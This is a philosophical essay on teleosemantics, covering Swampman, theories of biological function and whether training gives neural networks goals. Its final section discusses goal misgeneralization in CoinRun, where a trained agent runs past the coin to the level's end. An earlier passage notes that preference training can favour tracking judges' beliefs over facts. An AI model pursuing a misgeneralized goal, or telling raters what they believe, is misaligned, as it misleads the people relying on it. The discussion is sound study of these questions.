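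### Does feeling require living tissue?

Some philosophers and scientists think that feeling depends on what a creature is made of. In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Block replied on Twitter that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by electrochemical signals, and that we would be foolish to think this unimportant. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block argues in his 2026 article "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" that many theories of consciousness neglect a compelling alternative, that the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations are themselves necessary for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds that consciousness and life are inseparable, according to Gardels' *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*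 (2026).

Pelczar contrasts two reasons for thinking that only living things can feel. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that only biological material can perform the functions that consciousness requires. Block thinks that even a silicon brain that performed all the same functions might lack feeling, because biology contributes something besides a function. A teleofunctionalist can accept Cao's claim, since it would mean only that nonbiological material can't perform the functions pain was selected for. Block's claim threatens teleofunctionalism itself, because it implies that no function, selected or otherwise, is enough for feeling.

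Being alive is also different from having evolved. The table shows whether various creatures could feel pain if feeling required selected functions, living tissue or, as Pelczar proposes, only the right relations between a brain's inputs and outputs.

| Creature | Selected functions | Living tissue | Inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mammal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chance duplicate of a person | No | Yes | Yes |
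| A non-living creature that evolved by natural selection | Yes, if selection gave it the right functions | No | Yes, if its inputs and outputs resemble ours |
| A new robot with the inputs and outputs of a human brain | No | No | Yes |

Block's observation holds for all the systems that we are sure can feel, but they are also all products of natural selection, so it supports a requirement of selection history equally well. To decide between Block's view and that requirement, we would need to know whether a creature in one of the middle rows can feel, and we have no such creature to examine.

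Pelczar's argument depends on his claim that flipping the switch leaves Blocky's beliefs unchanged, which he supports partly by appealing to evolution. Genes that build brains spread mainly because of what those brains make bodies do, and Pelczar concludes that believing and other cognitive properties are properties of a brain's inputs and outputs. He admits an opponent could say that thinking depends on how the brain produces behaviour as well as on the behaviour it produces. Block could say that a silicon part might change what someone believes even if their behaviour stayed the same.

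Pelczar doesn't use the evolutionary argument for feelings, where it faces a difficulty. Selection can favour a feeling only through what it leads an animal to do. If the woman's ancestors would have guarded their burnt hands just as well in a state that didn't hurt, the hurting isn't why selection favoured their pain. So anyone who wants to define the feeling by its selected function must show either that hurting does something an unfeeling state could not do, or that hurting is nothing more than the state's role, which Block denies.

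## Does a creature with no selection history have a mind?

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson believed that Swampman would have no thoughts. Part of his reason, which Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds*, was that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends because it "never cognized anything in the first place".

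That reason concerns Swampman's lack of a personal past, not natural selection, and it is a good reason to deny him some everyday mental states, since nobody can remember a father he never met. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, accepts that a replica of himself might be unable to think about Papineau's wife. But he admits it would seem odd to deny that the replica could represent the water around it as wet, or the dry bank as a good place to sit. If it then waded to the bank, an onlooker would say it intended to get out of the water.

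Philosophers have since used Swampman against theories that rely on selected functions. The objection goes roughly like this:

What someone believes, wants or intends depends on what they are able and disposed to do now. Swampman can do whatever Davidson could do, and would do it in the same circumstances. So what was true of Davidson's mind is true of Swampman's, except for attributions that require a particular past. But nothing in Swampman has a selected function, so selected functions can't be what makes everyday attributions true.

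Everyday practice seems to support the premise about what someone can do now. The onlooker watches how Swampman moves and listens to what he says, and she doesn't ask who his parents were. If she learned about the lightning, she would be astonished but would probably still say he wanted to get dry.

Swampman is as much a problem for a whole-organism account as for a brain-centred one, if the account relies on selection. Neither his capacity to flee from danger nor his neurons have a selection history. Someone who defines intentions by present capacities alone does not face this problem. Swampman would also pass Bratman's test for intending, because he makes plans and sticks to them.

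Papineau shows that the worry arises for ordinary animals as well as for Swampman. If we know what a frog's signal represents, we can predict when its snap will succeed. But success depends on how frogs and their surroundings are now, so their selection history seems to add nothing to the prediction. Success semantics, a theory that goes back to Frank Ramsey, offers the same predictions without that history. Like Papineau, its defenders tie the truth of a belief to the success of actions based on it, but they say that a desire is for whatever outcome usually results from it and makes it stop. Swampman can have beliefs and desires of this kind.

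### Intuition and the comparison with water

In *On Knowing the Meaning; With a Coda on Swampman*, Millikan (2010) argues that armchair analysis can't reveal the meanings of basic empirical terms, so she doesn't let intuitions about cases like Swampman decide what thoughts are. When speakers teach each other a word, they don't pass on a shared set of criteria for applying it. A toddler and a vet may recognise cats by different signs, and neither set defines what a cat is. If "belief" works like this, our readiness to say that Swampman has beliefs shows only that he has the signs by which we usually recognise believers.

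This would undermine the intuition as evidence against Millikan's theory, but it wouldn't support the theory. Someone who thought beliefs were states of an immortal soul could dismiss contrary intuitions in the same way. Millikan needs a separate reason to think that a selection history is what makes ordinary believers believers.

Defenders of teleosemantics often compare the mind to water, which people could recognise without knowing its chemistry. Hilary Putnam imagined a liquid, XYZ, that has all of water's familiar properties but a different composition. XYZ would not be water, and nobody thinks that its mere possibility refutes the claim that water is H2O. Likewise, Swampman could have every outward sign of a mind but lack its underlying nature. As Papineau points out, this reply works only because Swampman is imaginary. If swamps regularly produced people, apparent thinkers would not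 all share a selection history.

Peter Schulte objects that a shared property need not be a thing's nature. Water's nature is to be H₂O, because its composition explains why it behaves as it does. Water is also the liquid that covers 71% of the earth, but that isn't its nature. Selection doesn't seem to explain how a mental state works now. Swampman's states work just as Davidson's did, so the explanation presumably lies in something the two share, such as the structure of their brains.

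Schulte suggests that teleosemanticists should appeal instead to the everyday idea that a false judgement falls short of a standard. Papineau doubts that this will help. If the standard is that people really ought to judge truly, selection can't account for it, just as the fact that our knuckles may have evolved for hitting gives us no reason to hit anyone. If the standard is only a convention about what counts as correct, like the rule against wearing socks with sandals, then any theory that distinguishes true beliefs from false ones can account for it without appealing to history. The idea might also be that our capacity for judgement is designed to judge truly. Selection would explain that, but people who think Swampman has beliefs deny that the everyday concept of belief involves design.

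### Papineau's argument from natural kinds

Papineau therefore tries to show that selection explains what Schulte says it can't. His argument has six steps:

1. Members of a natural kind share many properties, so that having some of them makes it likely that a thing has the others. All samples of water, for instance, have the same density, boiling point and conductivity.
2. These properties mostly don't cause one another, so they must have a common cause. That common cause is the essence of the kind. For water, it is the molecular structure.
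3. The common cause can lie in the past. Copies of *Moby Dick* contain the same words because they all derive from one original. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies can all swoop because selection for catching insects in flight acted on each lineage separately.
4. Representational systems in different animals also share many properties.
5. These systems evolved separately many times, so common ancestry doesn't explain the similarities. The common cause is selection for fitting behaviour to circumstances.
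6. So representing something consists in having a state that selection shaped for this purpose, and Swampman has no such states.

Papineau supports the fourth step by listing five properties of representational systems. Such a system links inner states to behaviour that suits outside conditions. It usually has a range of these states, as a frog has different signals for insects in different directions. It can detect the same thing from varied evidence, as a monkey recognises a leopard from different angles or when something partly hides it. It works in stages, for example by detecting edges before solid shapes. Conditioning adjusts it, so the animal learns new signs of a thing and better responses to it. Papineau thinks any system with one of these properties will typically have the rest.

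This gives Papineau an answer to Schulte. The structure of Davidson's brain explains why the five properties occurred in Davidson, but not why they occur together in so many unrelated animals. In Swampman, they occur together by luck. In 2001, Papineau defended teleosemantics only as a claim about the actual world, and allowed that a large population of Swampmen in some other possible world might have beliefs. He now holds that "belief" names a kind constituted by its selection history, so Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

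However, selection can explain a pattern across a kind without being what makes each thing a member of it. Papineau says that nothing is an aerial insectivore unless selection shaped it to catch flying insects. But if lightning produced a swallow that lived on flies it caught in the air, a biologist would surely call it an aerial insectivore, because that is how it feeds. A similar claim is more plausible for tigers, since an animal with no tiger ancestors arguably isn't a tiger, however much it looks like one. But Papineau compares representation to aerial insectivores, not to tigers, because representation evolved many times.

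The common cause could instead be the task of finding things at a distance from incomplete evidence, which may explain the pattern just as well as natural selection does. Any creature with that task will do better with several of the five properties, and an engineer building one would probably include them.

### Can an analysis of everyday concepts use the same reply?

Papineau offers teleosemantics as a discovery about what representation is, so he can grant that Swampman might satisfy the everyday concept. Someone who claims to explain what people mean by "she intends to catch the bus" can't concede this. Competent speakers would apply "intends" to Swampman after hearing the whole story, which is a problem if the word means having a state or capacity with a certain selected function.

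The analyst could argue that everyday mental terms already refer to a hidden nature, as "gold" does. When people learn that a yellow nugget is iron pyrites, they stop calling it gold and admit that they were wrong. They probably wouldn't treat Swampman the same way. For centuries, many people believed that God had made Adam out of dust, without parents, and they readily said that Adam was afraid and tried to hide. A creature therefore doesn't seem to need ancestors for everyday mental terms to apply to it. It might still need a purpose, since Adam was supposed to have had a maker, and this leaves some room for Schulte's suggestion about standards.

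Neander discusses the case in *Swampman meets swampcow* (1996). She had earlier disagreed with Millikan by defending the historical theory of functions as conceptual analysis. But she analysed the concept that modern biologists use, and biologists know about selection, whereas no comparable group of specialists decides how to use "intends".

The water reply thus suits a theory about the hidden nature of inner states better than it suits a whole-organism account. If everyday terms describe capacities and conduct, it is hard to see how a creature with all the same capacities and conduct could lack what the terms describe. A whole-organism theorist could answer that capacities with different histories differ in kind, but ordinary speakers don't distinguish capacities by their histories. The theorist could also follow Godfrey-Smith's suggestion and recommend selected functions as an addition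 to folk psychology rather than an analysis of it.

### Functions without a selection history

Another response is to accept that mental states have functions but define functions without reference to selection. If a thing's function were simply whatever it does, Swampman's organs would have functions, but nothing could malfunction. It is hard to find a definition on which Swampman's heart has a function and a diseased heart still has the function it fails to perform.

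Bence Nanay proposes a modal account, one that concerns what would happen as well as what does, in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*. In outline:

> A trait has the function $F$ if its doing $F$ would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness.

"Would" refers to possible situations that are fairly similar to the actual one. If a failing heart were pumping properly, it would help to keep its owner alive, so pumping is still its function. Wiggling your ears would also help you if it killed every approaching predator, but that situation is too far from reality to give ear-wiggling that function. Nanay says the required similarity depends on what we are trying to explain. Swampman's heart would help him by pumping, so pumping is its function.

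Nanay also thinks historical accounts are circular. They define the function of a heart by what earlier hearts did, but the most plausible way to decide whether something is a heart is by its function. Millikan avoids the circle by classifying hearts by descent.

Nanay's account gives Swampman's heart a function, but it covers only some of his mental states. To pick up a cup, you have to represent roughly where it is, how big it is and how heavy it is. Nanay calls the states that guide such actions pragmatic representations, and they are the only mental states he applies his account to. On his view, such a state represents the cup's position if carrying information about that position would contribute to your fitness. He leaves out beliefs and desires, partly because a belief about the differences between iPhones and BlackBerries has no clear connection with fitness. So Swampman can represent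 the position of a branch as he reaches for it, but the account leaves open whether he intends to climb out of the swamp.

*Rethinking Biological Functions*, by Dong and Piccinini, defends Maley and Piccinini's 2017 account, another version of the view that functions are contributions to an organism's goals. These goals include development and helping others as well as survival and reproduction. A type of trait must make its contribution regularly, which excludes luck. If a man's headache sends him out to buy painkillers just before a bomb destroys his office, the headache saves his life, but headaches don't have the function of saving people from bombs. By contrast, if a mutation enables a bacterium to digest a new kind of sugar, the new trait has a function even before any selection for it. A trait malfunctions if it fails to make its usual contribution at the right rate in the right situation,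 so digestion that slows down while someone is running hard is not a malfunction.

Dong and Piccinini don't discuss Swampman. On their account, his heart presumably has a function because it helps him survive, but only if it is the same type of trait as an ordinary heart. It is if structure and activity determine the type, but if ancestry does, the account depends on history after all. Whether it is the same type matters more if the lightning copies a patient with a leaking heart valve. Dong and Piccinini would have to compare the copy's valve with healthy valves to call it faulty, and those all belong to creatures with ancestors. Nanay can call it faulty without that comparison, because the copy would be better off if its valve closed properly.

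Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, defines functions by both history and goals. A thing has the function of producing an effect if the explanation of the thing's origin makes it normal for the thing to produce that effect and thereby help whatever produced the thing reach a "homestate". A homestate is a condition that a system tends to reach from many starting points by adjusting to disturbances. For example, a pigeon blown off course by the wind corrects its flight and still gets home. A candle flame's upright shape isn't a homestate, because after a gust the surrounding air pushes the flame back into shape and the flame adjusts nothing.

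Capraru argues that requiring natural selection would exclude some real functions. In an example of Philip Kitcher's, a moth's wing pattern hides it from predators. A few moths with even better patterns appear, but something unrelated, such as insecticide, kills them before these patterns can spread. Chance has preserved the old pattern, but its function is still to hide the moths. However, if any past contribution to reproduction were enough to give a trait a function, too many effects would count as functions. A pig's ears might once have frightened off a wolf and saved the pig's life, but frightening wolves isn't what its descendants' ears are for. Capraru excludes this effect because one lucky escape does not explain why those descendants have ears.

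Capraru accepts that Swampman's traits have no functions, since the pumping of earlier hearts doesn't explain why his heart exists. But Swampman has homestates, because Capraru attributes these to anything that adjusts its behaviour in the right way, and Swampman would keep trying different routes until he reached dry land. A whole-organism theorist who wants to say that Swampman intends to reach land might do better to appeal to homestates than to functions. However, a target-seeking missile also has homestates, and few people would say that it intends anything.

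| What gives a trait its function | Is Swampman's heart for pumping? | Is a diseased human heart that can't pump still for pumping? |
|---|---|---|
| What it does now | Yes | No |
| Past selection (Millikan) | No | Yes |
| What it would do for fitness (Nanay) | Yes | Yes |
| What its type regularly does for organisms' goals (Dong and Piccinini) | Probably | Yes |
| History together with homestates (Capraru) | No | Yes |

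### A dilemma for theories without history

Nanay's account gives the answers that Swampman's defenders want about both hearts. But Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that theories of content that don't appeal to history face a dilemma, because they depend on what parts of an organism would do in certain conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, although it wouldn't dissolve in water, because we judge its solubility by what it would do in standard conditions, without the cling film. A knight in armour, however, isn't vulnerable, because we do take the armour into account. Defenders of these theories have to decide whether an organism's actual body and surroundings are more like the cling film or the armour.

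On theories that take the actual body and surroundings into account, organisms lose their representations too easily. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, a visual state represents something only if the visual system is disposed to correct the state when it doesn't match. Someone in total darkness can't correct any visual state, but they can still picture things or hallucinate. Nanay's theory has a similar problem with a protected animal whose keepers control its breeding so completely that nothing it does affects its fitness. The theory implies that the animal has no pragmatic representations and so can't act, though it plainly does.

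To set aside obstacles such as darkness and cages, defenders of these theories have to ask what would happen in standard conditions, where the organs are healthy and properly connected and the environment is suitable. Hundertmark thinks these conditions are most plausibly standard because everything in them works as designed. In organisms, design comes from selection, so these theories would depend on history after all, and Swampman would again have no thoughts.

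Nanay could reply that the animal's cage might easily have been open, and that its information would have been useful then. He gives a similar answer about a man who catches a live hand grenade. The man's accurate representation of the grenade's position leads to his death, but in a similar situation the same information would have helped him duck. However, Nanay lets our explanatory interests decide which situations are similar enough. Hundertmark notes that this is awkward because the theory is meant to explain how states such as interests can be about anything.

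The claim that standard conditions come from design is less secure. Nobody designed sugar, yet we know the standard conditions for testing whether it is soluble. Sungho Choi argues that standard conditions depend on the disposition in question. Whether a metal is superconductive depends on how it behaves at very low temperatures, but water isn't fragile just because it would shatter at those temperatures. A defender of Swampman could propose that the standard conditions for his eyes are those in which they help to keep him alive. But almost any response would keep him alive in some surroundings, so the proposal needs a further restriction that doesn't rely on his species' past. Hundertmark allows that someone might supply one. He thinks theories about types of trait, like Piccinini's, are the best response to the dilemma, though he doubts that they avoid examples like Swampman. The dilemma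 therefore shows that theories without history are incomplete, but it doesn't refute them.

### Looking for the function in the heart itself

Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth, who study goals and agency in AI alignment research, want an account of function in terms of a thing's present structure. Kumar accepts that evolution explains how things with functions came to exist, but he wants to know which present features of a heart give it the function of pumping. A heart formed by chance would work the same way, so he thinks it would have the same function.

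Wentworth proposes to find functions by looking for short descriptions. Suppose someone spends decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into an almost solid sphere. Describing the shape of every piece separately would take a long time. It is much quicker to say that the pieces fill a sphere as completely as possible and then add whatever details are left over. More generally, we can treat a thing as optimised for some objective if the shortest program that generates a description of it has the form

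$$\underset{x}{\arg\max}\ \text{objective}(x) \quad \text{subject to constraints on } x$$

and is much shorter than any program of another form. A heart would probably pass this test with pumping as the objective, and so would Swampman's, because the test ignores history. How much shorter the description is depends on what an observer already knows. But once that is settled, it is a matter of fact whether mentioning the objective makes the description shorter.

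It is less clear how such a test explains what a heart is *supposed* to do. Steve Petersen, who distinguishes a hammer's function from functions that a living thing has for itself, raised this doubt in discussion. Perhaps the shortest description of a diseased heart is "a pump with a leaking valve", which mentions both its purpose and its fault. But as the damage gets worse, mentioning pumping shortens the description less and less. Eventually the heart would have no function by this test, whereas on Millikan's view even a completely useless heart is still for pumping.

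Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, calls something "structurally optimized" if its structure reflects a purpose, and "historically optimized" if some process actually optimized it. If structure is enough for meaning, Swampman has thoughts. But there are so many gas particles in space that some will at some moment form the symbols "1+1=2", which would then be a true statement that nobody wrote. A commenter replied that the gas contains nothing that produces or uses messages, whereas Swampman has systems that do both. This reply seems right. Millikan also requires a producer and a consumer, and one could keep that requirement without accepting her further claim that selection shaped them to work together.

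Demski also considers how Swampman could come to have thoughts even if history is necessary. Swampman's first thoughts would be about nothing, but his brain would begin to correct them as he looked around and thought about his situation. Garson's rule allows something similar, because competition within Swampman's brain could give functions to new connections. So Swampman might have no thoughts at first and many by the end of the week. His friends would attribute beliefs and intentions to him from the first day, so on this view they would be wrong at first and gradually become right, without noticing any change.

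## Can training give an artificial system goals?

Like Swampman, an artificial neural network has no ancestors, but training changes it according to how well it performs. If this is enough like natural selection, the network's internal states could have functions, and the network might have goals in the way a hoverfly has purposes.

### How training changes a network

A neural network is a large formula that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as the probabilities that the photograph shows a cat or a dog. The result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In supervised learning, engineers give the network examples together with the correct answers. A loss function measures how far each of the network's answers is from the correct one, and a method called gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that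 reduces the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The derivative is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight increased. If the derivative is 2 and $\eta$ is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes the weights as moving along the slope of a fixed landscape of error, and compares this to the fitness landscapes that biologists use to picture evolution. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned in this way to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

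In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct answer. The system acts, receives a number called a reward and observes what happens next. A system called DQN learned to play Atari games in this way from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each situation $s$ and action $a$, it estimates the total reward it can expect from then on, $Q(s,a)$. After each action, training moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

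$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

$R$ is the reward just received, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose climbing a ladder earns 0, grabbing a prize at the top earns 10, and both estimates start at 0. When the system first grabs the prize, the error is 10, so its estimate for grabbing rises. The next time it climbs the ladder, $R$ is still 0, but $Q(s',a')$ is now positive, so its estimate for climbing rises too, and climbing gets credit for the reward that comes later.

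### Is training a kind of selection?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection. Weights that reduce error tend to persist, much as traits that increase fitness do. On this view, the function of an arrangement of weights is whatever it does to reduce the loss.

In natural selection, organisms vary at random, and those with better variants leave more copies. Gradient descent is not random in this way, because it calculates which change will help. Goldstein and Levinstein think this doesn't matter, since both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also counts gradient descent as selection, and finds little harm in including searches biased towards improvement. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*,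 agrees that selection among synapses doesn't strictly require random variation. But he points out that when activity directs the growth of new synapses, there is less need to eliminate any afterwards.

A more serious difference is that natural selection works on variants that exist side by side, whereas ordinary gradient descent alters a single network. One tailor might make fifty jackets and keep the one that fits best, while another takes in a single jacket wherever it is loose. Both end up with a jacket that fits, but only the first tailor selected it from a set of variants. Each version of the network is arguably a modified copy of the previous one, so the versions arguably form a lineage, but no version has alternatives existing alongside it, so none leaves more copies than another.

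Garson's wider rule doesn't require copying, but it still requires competition, so a synapse that merely grows stronger through use gets no new function. Otherwise, almost every such change in the brain would create one. Gradient descent can also strengthen one weight without weakening any other, so by Garson's standard it looks more like construction than selection.

The best change to each weight depends on the values of the others, but that does not make the weights a population. No weight drives another out, since they all remain in the network and only their values change. Close interaction is not enough either. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, considers Peter Schulte's example of rocks that smash into each other as they roll down a mountain. The rocks affect each other's survival and interact with many others, as Garson's earlier account required, but they have no functions.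 Garson accepts that an adequate answer to Schulte requires a substantive revision of the theory.

Reinforcement learning fits Garson's rule better. A system tries different actions in similar situations, and those that lead to more reward become more frequent at the expense of the rest. Garson counts trial-and-error learning of this kind in animals as selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) cites a proof that one learning model, in the limit of continuous time, follows the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory. In their simplest form, these are

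$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

where $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ in a population, $f_i$ is its success and $\bar f$ is the average success. A type's share grows only if it does better than average, and the other types' combined share shrinks by the same amount. An artificial system's dispositions to act could therefore acquire functions on Garson's rule, if he extended it to machines. In 2012, he restricted it to biological systems, though he now thinks it may cover some social institutions.

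Another approach is to treat learning as a source of functions in its own right. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) takes this approach from Shea. Training preserves weights that have the right effects and modifies those that don't, so the effects help to explain why the weights have their present values. Such an explanation can't be enough to establish a function, because a leak in a gas hose may persist only because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, and the leak has no function. Butlin answers that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can build up complex adaptations and enable systems to produce outcomes robustly. Methods of learning also have their own functions, which come from evolution or designers.

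This approach seems better because it explains why a single network without rivals could have functions. Its drawback is that "function" then covers two kinds of history, much as "jade" covers two minerals. Both kinds of history are included because they play similar roles.

### Butlin's distinction between functions and goals

Hearts have functions but no goals, so a network that gains functions through training may still lack goals. Butlin starts from Dretske's account of action. On this account, an animal acts when an inner state causes its behaviour and the animal learned this connection because of what the state indicates, as with the rat that pressed a lever when a light was on. The image classifier AlexNet meets these conditions too. Images of pandas produce a certain pattern of activity in the network, the pattern leads to the answer "panda", and training strengthened this connection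 because the pattern indicates pandas. Butlin thinks AlexNet clearly isn't an agent and pursues no goal, so he concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak.

AlexNet's answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. DQN's actions do affect what it encounters next, and it can score well only by exploiting this. Butlin's proposal is, in outline:

> A system is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some outputs selectively in response to inputs, where this learning is influenced by how outputs affect later inputs and has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

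He holds that all agents, and only agents, have goals. Part of a system, such as a combination of weights, can have a function, but only the whole system can have goals, because the whole system is what interacts with its surroundings over an episode. This would help a whole-organism theorist, who needs a reason to attribute goals to the organism as well as functions to its traits.

Butlin's proposal excludes some systems that learn from rewards. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a system has to discover which of several slot machines pays best. Pulling a lever brings a reward but doesn't change the situation the system faces next, so under the proposal a system that solves only such problems generally isn't an agent. DQN remains an agent even if engineers switch off its learning once it plays well enough, because its earlier learning still explains what it does.

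A harder case is a network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's choice in every situation. Butlin says the copy isn't an agent, even if the two behave identically. The usefulness of climbing the ladder shaped DQN's learning directly, but it affected the copy only through the examples in its training data. Yet if both systems climb a ladder in a new level to reach a prize, an onlooker would say that both are trying to get it. Butlin accepts that current behaviour doesn't settle whether a system is an agent, and also that Swampman would not immediately be one. Anyone who found that conclusion about Swampman hard to believe will have the same difficulty with the copy.

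He limits what he means by a goal, which makes the result easier to accept. His account isn't meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or what makes an animal's behaviour goal-directed rather than habitual. So a system could have a goal in his sense without representing it. On Millikan's view, such a system might have purposes but would have no intentions.

### A language model with two stages of training

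A language model such as GPT-3 first learns from a huge amount of text. It assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a passage, and gradient descent then makes the actual next token more probable. Butlin considers this very similar to supervised learning, because the passage contains the correct answer and the model's prediction doesn't affect what it receives next. He therefore thinks a model with only this training has no goals. Like the network that copies DQN, it may still act as if it had a plan, because the people who wrote its training text had plans.

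Many models then go through a second stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, which learned this way, but doesn't say whether it is an agent.

His definition seems to give different answers depending on what counts as one output. If an output is a whole response, the model receives a prompt, responds and gets a reward, and the next prompt does not depend on its response. This resembles a bandit problem, so the model would have no goals. If each word is an output, each word changes the model's next input, and an early word can get credit for making a good ending possible. This resembles how DQN learned to climb the ladder, so the model would have a goal.

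Counting each word as a separate output seems more accurate, because the model takes in every word it has produced before it chooses the next. It also fits Butlin's remark that a language system can produce outputs for the sake of later ones only if its outputs affected its later inputs during training and it has a way to evaluate sequences of outputs. The second stage seems to meet both conditions, though the resulting goal extends only to the end of a response. A model that learned by reinforcement to repair software, by running commands and reading the results, would count as an agent however we divided up its outputs.

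Engineers can also use human preferences without reinforcement learning. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the responses people preferred and less likely to give those they rejected. They say it achieves results similar to those of reinforcement learning. The model can learn from a fixed collection of responses, so its own outputs need not affect its inputs during training. A model trained this way would apparently have no goals by Butlin's definition, while one that learned similar behaviour by reinforcement would have them. Few people who talked to both would say that only one was trying to help.

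### Do a network's internal states represent the world?

A system needs an inner representation of its goal or its surroundings to have an intention in Millikan's sense. Goldstein and Levinstein's main evidence that language models have representations is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The researchers never described the rules or the board, but the model learned to assign high probabilities to legal moves.

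To find out how, Li and colleagues trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. But it might have reconstructed the board from traces of the moves, even if the model itself never did. So the researchers altered the internal activity to match a different board, and the model's predictions changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the model uses these internal states to choose moves.

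Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that representing the world can be a means of predicting the next word. If so, training that rewards only prediction may still favour states that keep track of the world. The Othello result partly answers sceptics' common objection that a model trained only to predict text can't have states with the function of representing anything else. However, the moves in a game completely determine the board position, so the same state could represent the board or merely summarise the moves. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves say that the rules of Othello are a kind of language, which makes some moves grammatical and others not. They also cite Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that the activity of Llama-2 models encodes where cities and landmarks are. This is closer to representing the world, though the models learned about these places from text.

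Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think learning from text is a barrier. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. It is harder to show that a model's states have the *function* of carrying information about such things. The model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on text. But predicting tokens may be how it performs a further function, such as describing the world accurately.

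Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with a model that has already learned to follow instructions. Judges compare its responses only for factual accuracy, and direct preference optimisation then makes the more accurate ones more probable. Success now depends on whether the text matches the world. Training favours certain internal states because they carry information that makes the text accurate, so carrying that information becomes their function. An internal state with this function misrepresents a bridge if it leads the model to say that the bridge is in the wrong city. They also argue that learning from text alone may produce such functions in limited domains.

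The illustration assumes that judges can recognise the truth, but in practice they prefer what they believe is accurate. Training favours tracking the facts and tracking the judges' opinions equally if the judges are always right, but favours tracking their opinions when they share a misconception. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges' opinions usually depend on the facts, so tracking the facts explains most of the model's success. This is plausible for the location of a bridge, but less so for questions on which the judges are often mistaken.

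Neither paper concludes that language models have minds. Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside whether the models understand anything. Goldstein and Levinstein think that having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act. In 2024 they reviewed the evidence that language models have such dispositions, including some from games, and found it suggestive but inconclusive.

### The agent that ran past the coin

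If training can give a system a goal, it should also be possible to say which goal it has. An early experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows why this is difficult. It used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. The levels differed in other ways, and the agent became good at completing them.

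The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They concluded that it had learned to move right, not to get the coin.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. When the coin's position varied, the trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it, so its higher score may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

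Now suppose that a second laboratory wants an agent that runs to the right. It uses the same levels, but its program gives 10 points for reaching the place at the end where the coin happens to be, whether or not a coin is there. For every possible run $\tau$ through a training level,

$$R_{\text{coin}}(\tau) = R_{\text{right}}(\tau)$$

If both laboratories start with the same weights and make the same random choices, every update will be the same and the final networks will be identical. The record of what the agent saw, what it did and the rewards it received therefore supports "get the coin" and "go right" equally.

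Langosco and colleagues offer a formula that expresses this in terms of probability. They infer an agent's goal by asking which reward would best explain its behaviour:

$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R)$$

If two rewards agree on every possible training run, the agent's behaviour in training is equally probable under both. Observing that behaviour therefore gives us no reason to favour one goal over the other, so any preference between them must come from what we assumed beforehand.

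A follower of Millikan could point out that in the first laboratory, touching the coin caused the reward, and running right was only a way of reaching it. On this view, the agent's purpose is to get the coin, much as the hoverfly's purpose is to catch females. But this implies that two identical networks have different goals because of a line in a program that made no difference to any update. Neander's principle suggests the opposite answer, because training can't have favoured a response to coins if the agent never responded to them. The frog's signal raised the same problem, since flies and small dark moving things usually appeared together.

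Butlin's account suggests a third answer, that the agent's goal is reward, so it fails by its own standard when it runs past the coin. Langosco and colleagues compare such agents to humans, who were selected for reproductive success but tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Reward would then be the agent's goal only in the sense that reproduction is the goal of a man who has vowed celibacy. This doesn't settle what the agent is trying to reach in the game.

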